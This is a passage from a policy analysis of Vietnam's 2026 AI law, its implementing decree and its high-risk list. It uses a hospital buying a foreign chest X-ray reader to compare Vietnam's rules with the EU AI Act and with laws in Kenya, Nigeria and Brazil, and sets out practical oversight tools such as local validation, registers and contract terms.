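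It would be hard to prove that anyone had broken these rules. The law's eight defined terms do not include data quality or human oversight, and Article 15 of the decree sets no standard for either. Suppose a company trains an X-ray reader on 200,000 images from Seoul and 500 from Hanoi. The rules do not specify which population the data must represent, or how closely. The company could also cite the phrase "within technical capacity" and argue that 500 Vietnamese images were all it could get.

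The law also gives the duty on operational data to the provider, which is the wrong party, or at least not the only right one. A clinic can see that its X-ray machine is producing dark images and a foreign provider can't, but the clinic's own data duty under Article 14 covers only safety and confidentiality.

The rules on oversight have a similar gap. They cover one of the four conditions for meaningful oversight, the practical ability to intervene, and part of another, the necessary knowledge, since the provider must explain the system's risks. Neither Article 14 nor the decree's Article 15 requires the person who intervenes to have training, enough time or the authority to overrule the system. A hospital could therefore arguably comply by giving an exhausted, untrained junior doctor the means to switch the system off.

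Article 7 prohibits "obstructing, disabling, or falsifying" the human control that the law requires. A manager who switched off an override function would clearly break this rule, and one who forbade staff to use it, as some managers did in Poland's employment service, probably would too. "Falsifying" might cover an employee who records a review that never took place. It is much less clear whether an employer obstructs oversight by allowing a reviewer only 30 seconds per case, which is probably the more common problem.

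Under Article 27, government officials also remain responsible for reviewing what an AI system produces, and AI may not take over their legal authority to decide. These rules would not have changed much in Telangana, where officials already had the final decision on ration cards but followed the software.

### What is on the high-risk list

The list contains 46 kinds of system. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) counts 31 in transport, seven in ethnic and religious affairs, three in education, two each in healthcare and banking, and one in judicial proceedings. A system is high-risk only if it matches the description of an entry on the list, so use in one of these sectors is not enough.

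LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives those descriptions. Both healthcare entries concern robots that take part in surgery or treat a patient's body. The list does not include software that reads X-rays or eye photographs, or tools like Penda's AI Consult.

Many entries apply only if the system works without a person's approval. A bank's lending software, for example, is high-risk if it makes the final decision on a large enough loan without a credit officer's independent approval. This sensibly limits the number of systems a small regulator has to supervise, but a bank can take its software off the list by adding an approval step. The description doesn't require that the officer have the time or information to disagree. In Pakistan, trained doctors did much worse when their AI advice contained errors, even though they were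 free to reject it.

One better-designed entry covers software that scores applications for benefits under ethnic policies, if officials base their decisions on the score, so the system is high-risk even when a person signs the decision. Another covers software that stops such benefits on suspicion of fraud without independent verification first. That verification is close to the field check that families in Telangana needed. Those entries are limited to ethnic and religious affairs, and the list has no entry for a model like Kenya's, which sets health insurance premiums for the general population.

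Outside transport, six of the 15 listed systems need a certificate from an outside body. Providers can assess the other nine themselves.

### A hospital that buys a foreign X-ray reader

Suppose a public hospital in the Mekong Delta has one radiologist and buys software from a South Korean company to read chest X-rays. The software gives a score and a doctor makes the diagnosis. The company is the provider, but if a Vietnamese distributor sells the product under its own brand, the distributor is the provider instead.

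The software is not high-risk under the current list. It is probably not medium-risk either, because the doctors know they are using AI. The table compares the rules that apply to the hospital now with those that would apply if the prime minister added such software to the list.

| | If X-ray readers were on the list | Under the current list |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of training data | The company must manage it | No specific duty in the AI law |
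| Human control | The company must design for it and the hospital must maintain it | A general principle that people can intervene |
| Check before use | Conformity assessment | None under the AI law |
| Serious incident | Both must report or help to report it | The same |
| Patient harmed although everyone followed the rules | The hospital pays compensation and may then claim it back from the company | No special rule |
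| Foreign company's presence | At least a legal contact point in Vietnam | No requirement |

Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law Foundation and Outlook* (2026) explains that if a system needs outside certification, its foreign provider must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative in Vietnam, not just a contact point.

The compensation rule would help an injured patient, who could claim from a nearby hospital instead of a company in Seoul. It would be risky for the hospital, because its right to recover the money from the company is subject to their contract. A large seller could exclude that right, and a district hospital may not have a lawyer to check the terms.

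Even with the software on the list, the company might be able to complete the assessment without testing it on any patients from the Mekong Delta. The requirement for representative data suggests that the company should run such a test, but Article 14 does not mandate one.

Other rules may fill part of the gap. Article 6 of the law calls for AI in healthcare to be reliable "under real-world conditions of use" and leaves the details to ministries. Vietnam's Ministry of Health defines medical devices broadly enough to include diagnostic software, so device regulation would normally cover the X-ray reader. The ministry also insists that doctors supervise and validate final treatment decisions, according to Nhan Dan's *Building a legal framework for the use of AI in healthcare*. That protects patients only when the doctor can recognise a wrong score, and this hospital has one radiologist to do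 so.

### Reporting incidents

The duty to report serious incidents applies to systems in every tier. Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam* describes the procedure:

1. The provider or deployer confirms the incident as soon as it has enough initial information, without waiting for a full investigation.
2. The provider files a preliminary report through a government portal. The limit is 72 hours for an emergency or loss of control and five working days for other serious incidents. The deployer files it if nobody can reach the provider.
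3. A report on how the problem was fixed follows within 15 days.

Reporting does not count as an admission of fault, which should make people more willing to report. The authorities can order a suspension, a recall or a new assessment.

The procedure suits sudden failures, such as a surgical robot injuring a patient. The X-ray reader's most dangerous mistake, clearing a patient who has tuberculosis, has no immediate visible effect. If the patient dies eight months later, the family and the hospital may never connect the death with the software's score, in which case there will be no incident to confirm. The incident rules do not require the hospital to test a sample of the patients the software clears.

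### Sandboxes and deadlines

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a new system under official supervision while the authorities relax some of the usual rules. In Vietnam, a successful trial can support a later conformity assessment or reduce the company's duties. VCI Legal points out that approval covers only the trial and is not a licence to sell the product.

The decree divides trials into three levels. A provincial government can approve trials at the lower two levels if they stay within its province, and a ministry approves those that cross provincial borders. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, approves trials at the third level. This level includes systems that process sensitive personal data, so a trial that used identifiable patient records could need the ministry's approval. If the system directly threatens life or health, the company must also have liability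 insurance or a similar guarantee. These precautions are reasonable, but they could make a sandbox too expensive for a university team with a small grant.

The deadlines for high-risk systems depend on when each one started running. Here is how they work for a system in healthcare:

| System starts running | Must comply before |
|---|---|
| 14 August 2026 | 1 September 2027 |
| 20 August 2026 | 1 March 2027 |
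| 10 February 2027 | 1 March 2027 |

Decision 33, which contains the list, took effect on 15 August 2026 and gave older systems in healthcare, education and finance the longest time to comply. Older systems in other sectors have until 1 March 2027. A hospital that installed a surgical robot six days after a neighbouring hospital did has six months less to comply. During the transition, older systems can keep running unless the authorities find a risk of serious harm.

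### The EU articles and UNESCO's position

Vietnam took many of the law's concepts from the EU's AI Act of 2024, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*. The EU's wording is more specific where Vietnam's is weakest.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires data for high-risk systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". Providers must check the data for gaps and biases and take account of the geographical setting where people will use the system. The Korean company in the example would find it harder to defend its 500 images from Hanoi under that rule, although "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible" are open to interpretation.

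Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that a system enable its overseers to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It also makes deployers responsible for the relevance of input data that they control, so a clinic with dark X-rays would have a duty of its own. Even the EU's rules do not set a minimum time per case or a maximum workload.

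The two laws also classify different products as high-risk. Under the AI Act as passed, AI that is itself a medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside assessment, as it does for most diagnostic software. The X-ray reader would therefore be high-risk in Germany but not in Vietnam.

The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under that proposal, Vietnamese hospitals with listed systems would have to comply before European ones, although the EU has far more assessors and regulators.

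UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, takes a broader position in its non-binding 2021 recommendation on AI ethics: "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." UNESCO accepts that people may hand over control in limited contexts because a system works better, provided that people make that choice and remain responsible.

It is hard to define a life and death decision. Missed tuberculosis can kill, so a strict interpretation would forbid screening X-rays without a human reader, which WHO allows. It makes more sense to apply the sentence to the programme as a whole, which people still control even if a doctor doesn't look at every X-ray.

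### Existing law and new bills

A country without an AI law may still have useful rules. Townsend, Sihlahla and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping the regulatory landscape of AI in healthcare in Africa*, examined 12 African countries. They found little law written specifically for medical AI, but existing laws, such as those on data protection, already applied to parts of it.

Section 35 of Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019, for example, gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. They can ask the organisation to reconsider or to make a new decision by other means. Florence Atieno, whose appeal against her insurance premium failed because the amount was too small, might have used this right. The insurer could reply that the insurance law authorises its method, which is one of the exceptions, or that the decision was not "solely" automated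 because it involved a volunteer's visit. Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 has a similar rule and requires safeguards that include human intervention.

This approach leaves gaps when a regulator decides a product is outside its scope, as Kenya's medical device regulator did with Penda's AI Consult. Legislators in Kenya and Nigeria have also drafted bills that deal with AI directly.

Brazil's 2018 data protection law originally gave people the right to have a person review automated decisions. A 2019 amendment kept the right to a review but dropped the requirement that a person carry it out, so a company may be able to use another program for the review. In December 2024 the Senate passed an AI bill, No. 2338/2023, that would give people affected by high-risk systems a right to human review, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

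Vietnam's law defines an affected person and entitles that person to general information about how a high-risk system works, but not to have a decision reconsidered. Anyone who wants to challenge a decision would need to rely on ordinary complaint procedures.

### Other tools

**Local validation** means that the buyer tests the product on its own patients and equipment before signing the contract. An Indian government policy body paid for such a test of competing eye-screening products before the trial in Punjab.

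The number of X-rays a hospital needs to test the software depends mainly on how rare the disease is. Suppose a hospital has X-rays from 100 patients with confirmed tuberculosis and the software finds 90 of them. Its true sensitivity, the share of cases it detects, could plausibly be between about 83% and 94%. If there were only 10 such patients and the software found nine, the range would be about 60% to 98%, which is too wide to be of much use. If one patient in 100 has the disease, the hospital needs about 10,000 X-rays to collect 100 cases. A large hospital may have that many in its archive, but a district clinic will not.

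**Shared testing.** Several hospitals or countries can pool their cases and test each product once. WHO already relies on shared tests by FIND for tuberculosis software. Neighbouring countries could do the same for other diseases. Companies must not have access to the test images, because they could train their products on them. Each site would still need a small check of its own equipment.

Regulators can also share what they learn. Nhan Dan reports that Vietnam's National Health Information Centre has joined a global network of health regulators run by HealthAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI in health.

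In an **impact assessment**, an agency writes down what could go wrong, who would suffer and what it will do about it. Article 27 of Vietnam's AI law requires one from agencies that operate high-risk systems, and also from those whose systems significantly affect human rights, social equality or public interests. The second requirement covers systems that aren't on the high-risk list, so it would probably apply to a Vietnamese version of Kenya's premium model, which isn't listed.

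The agency assesses itself, so it has a reason to be optimistic. The law makes it responsible for the report's accuracy and requires it to publish the report, except for secrets and personal data. Publication may matter more than the assessment. Kenya's insurer received a clear warning from consultants days before its launch, but the public learned of the warning only through journalists. A useful report would also need to include error rates, such as the share of poor households that the model overcharges.

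**Public registers.** People can use a register to see which AI systems the authorities and companies are using. Vietnam is building a national database and a portal that will publish a list of AI systems, the results of conformity assessments and penalties. Viet An Law notes an exemption for systems that serve the internal work of Communist Party, political, defence and security bodies. Providers of low-risk systems do not have to notify the ministry, so the hospital's X-ray reader might never appear on the list.

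A register is also of limited use for testing a system. Vietnam's law does not require providers to disclose source code, detailed algorithms or "parameter sets" to users or affected people. Kenya's insurer withheld the weights in its formula, and a Vietnamese agency could do the same. Inspectors, however, can demand logs and training data when they investigate a violation or an incident.

**Contract terms.** A buyer can get by contract what the law does not give it. In Vietnam the provider of a high-risk system has to keep logs and show them to state agencies, but Article 14 does not entitle the hospital to see them. The hospital could ask for these terms:

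- A record of every score, with the date and the software version.
- Notice before each update, and time to test it on stored X-rays.
- The right to compensation from the company if the software causes harm.
- A copy of the hospital's own data when the contract ends.

The first two would help a tuberculosis programme reset its threshold after an update like Lunit's. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission has published model contract clauses for AI that cover record-keeping and audits, and ministries in other countries could adapt them. One hospital has little power to negotiate with a foreign company, but a health ministry that buys for 60 hospitals has much more and has to write the terms only once.

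### Whether regulators can do the work

Critics of copying the EU's approach argue that poorer countries lack the institutions it depends on to write technical standards, accredit assessors, read reports and inspect systems. If nobody can do this work, honest companies wait for approvals that do not come, others ignore the law, and patients go without useful tools.

Vietnam's first months under the law offer some support for this. According to Viet An Law, organisations already running AI systems had to file a notice and a compliance plan through the new portal by the end of June 2026. Atsumi & Sakai's *Key Highlights of the Decree Implementing the Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the portal was still not fully working in late May. The list those organisations needed to check whether their systems were high-risk is dated 30 June. In May, VCI Legal also found it unclear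 which bodies were licensed to carry out conformity assessments.

Nhan Dan cites a 2024 health ministry survey in which 66% of health facilities lacked funding, 28% lacked information technology staff and 13% lacked data. A hospital with no technical staff can't do much monitoring, even if the decree requires it.

Supporters of regulation can point out that having no law also slows AI projects. Vietnam Law Magazine's *Novel provisions in the Law on Artificial Intelligence* reports that legal uncertainty had seriously obstructed many of them before the law passed. Supporters can also argue that the government has spread out the work. Existing healthcare systems have until September 2027 to comply. Ministries write the rules for their own sectors, so a device regulator that already knows X-ray machines can handle X-ray software. The law promises small companies help with assessment costs, free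 model documents and self-assessment tools. Because of the short list, most systems avoid inspection.

This reply is more convincing about timing than about staffing. A sandbox needs officials who can assess applications and supervise trials, which may take more skill than checking a form. Sector regulators can take on AI only if they accept responsibility for it and get the staff to do the work. Vietnam made its list manageable partly by leaving out the diagnostic tools that hospitals are most likely to buy.

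A country with fewer officials than Vietnam could start with the tools that need the least supervision. Standard contract terms and a public register of the government's own systems require a few lawyers and a website. A rule that no agency may stop a benefit before checking the facts needs no AI expertise, although it needs staff to check in person. Local tests could begin with the two or three products that the health ministry buys in the largest numbers. General duties on data quality can wait until someone can measure it, because without a standard, an inspector can only check that the company has filled in the form.
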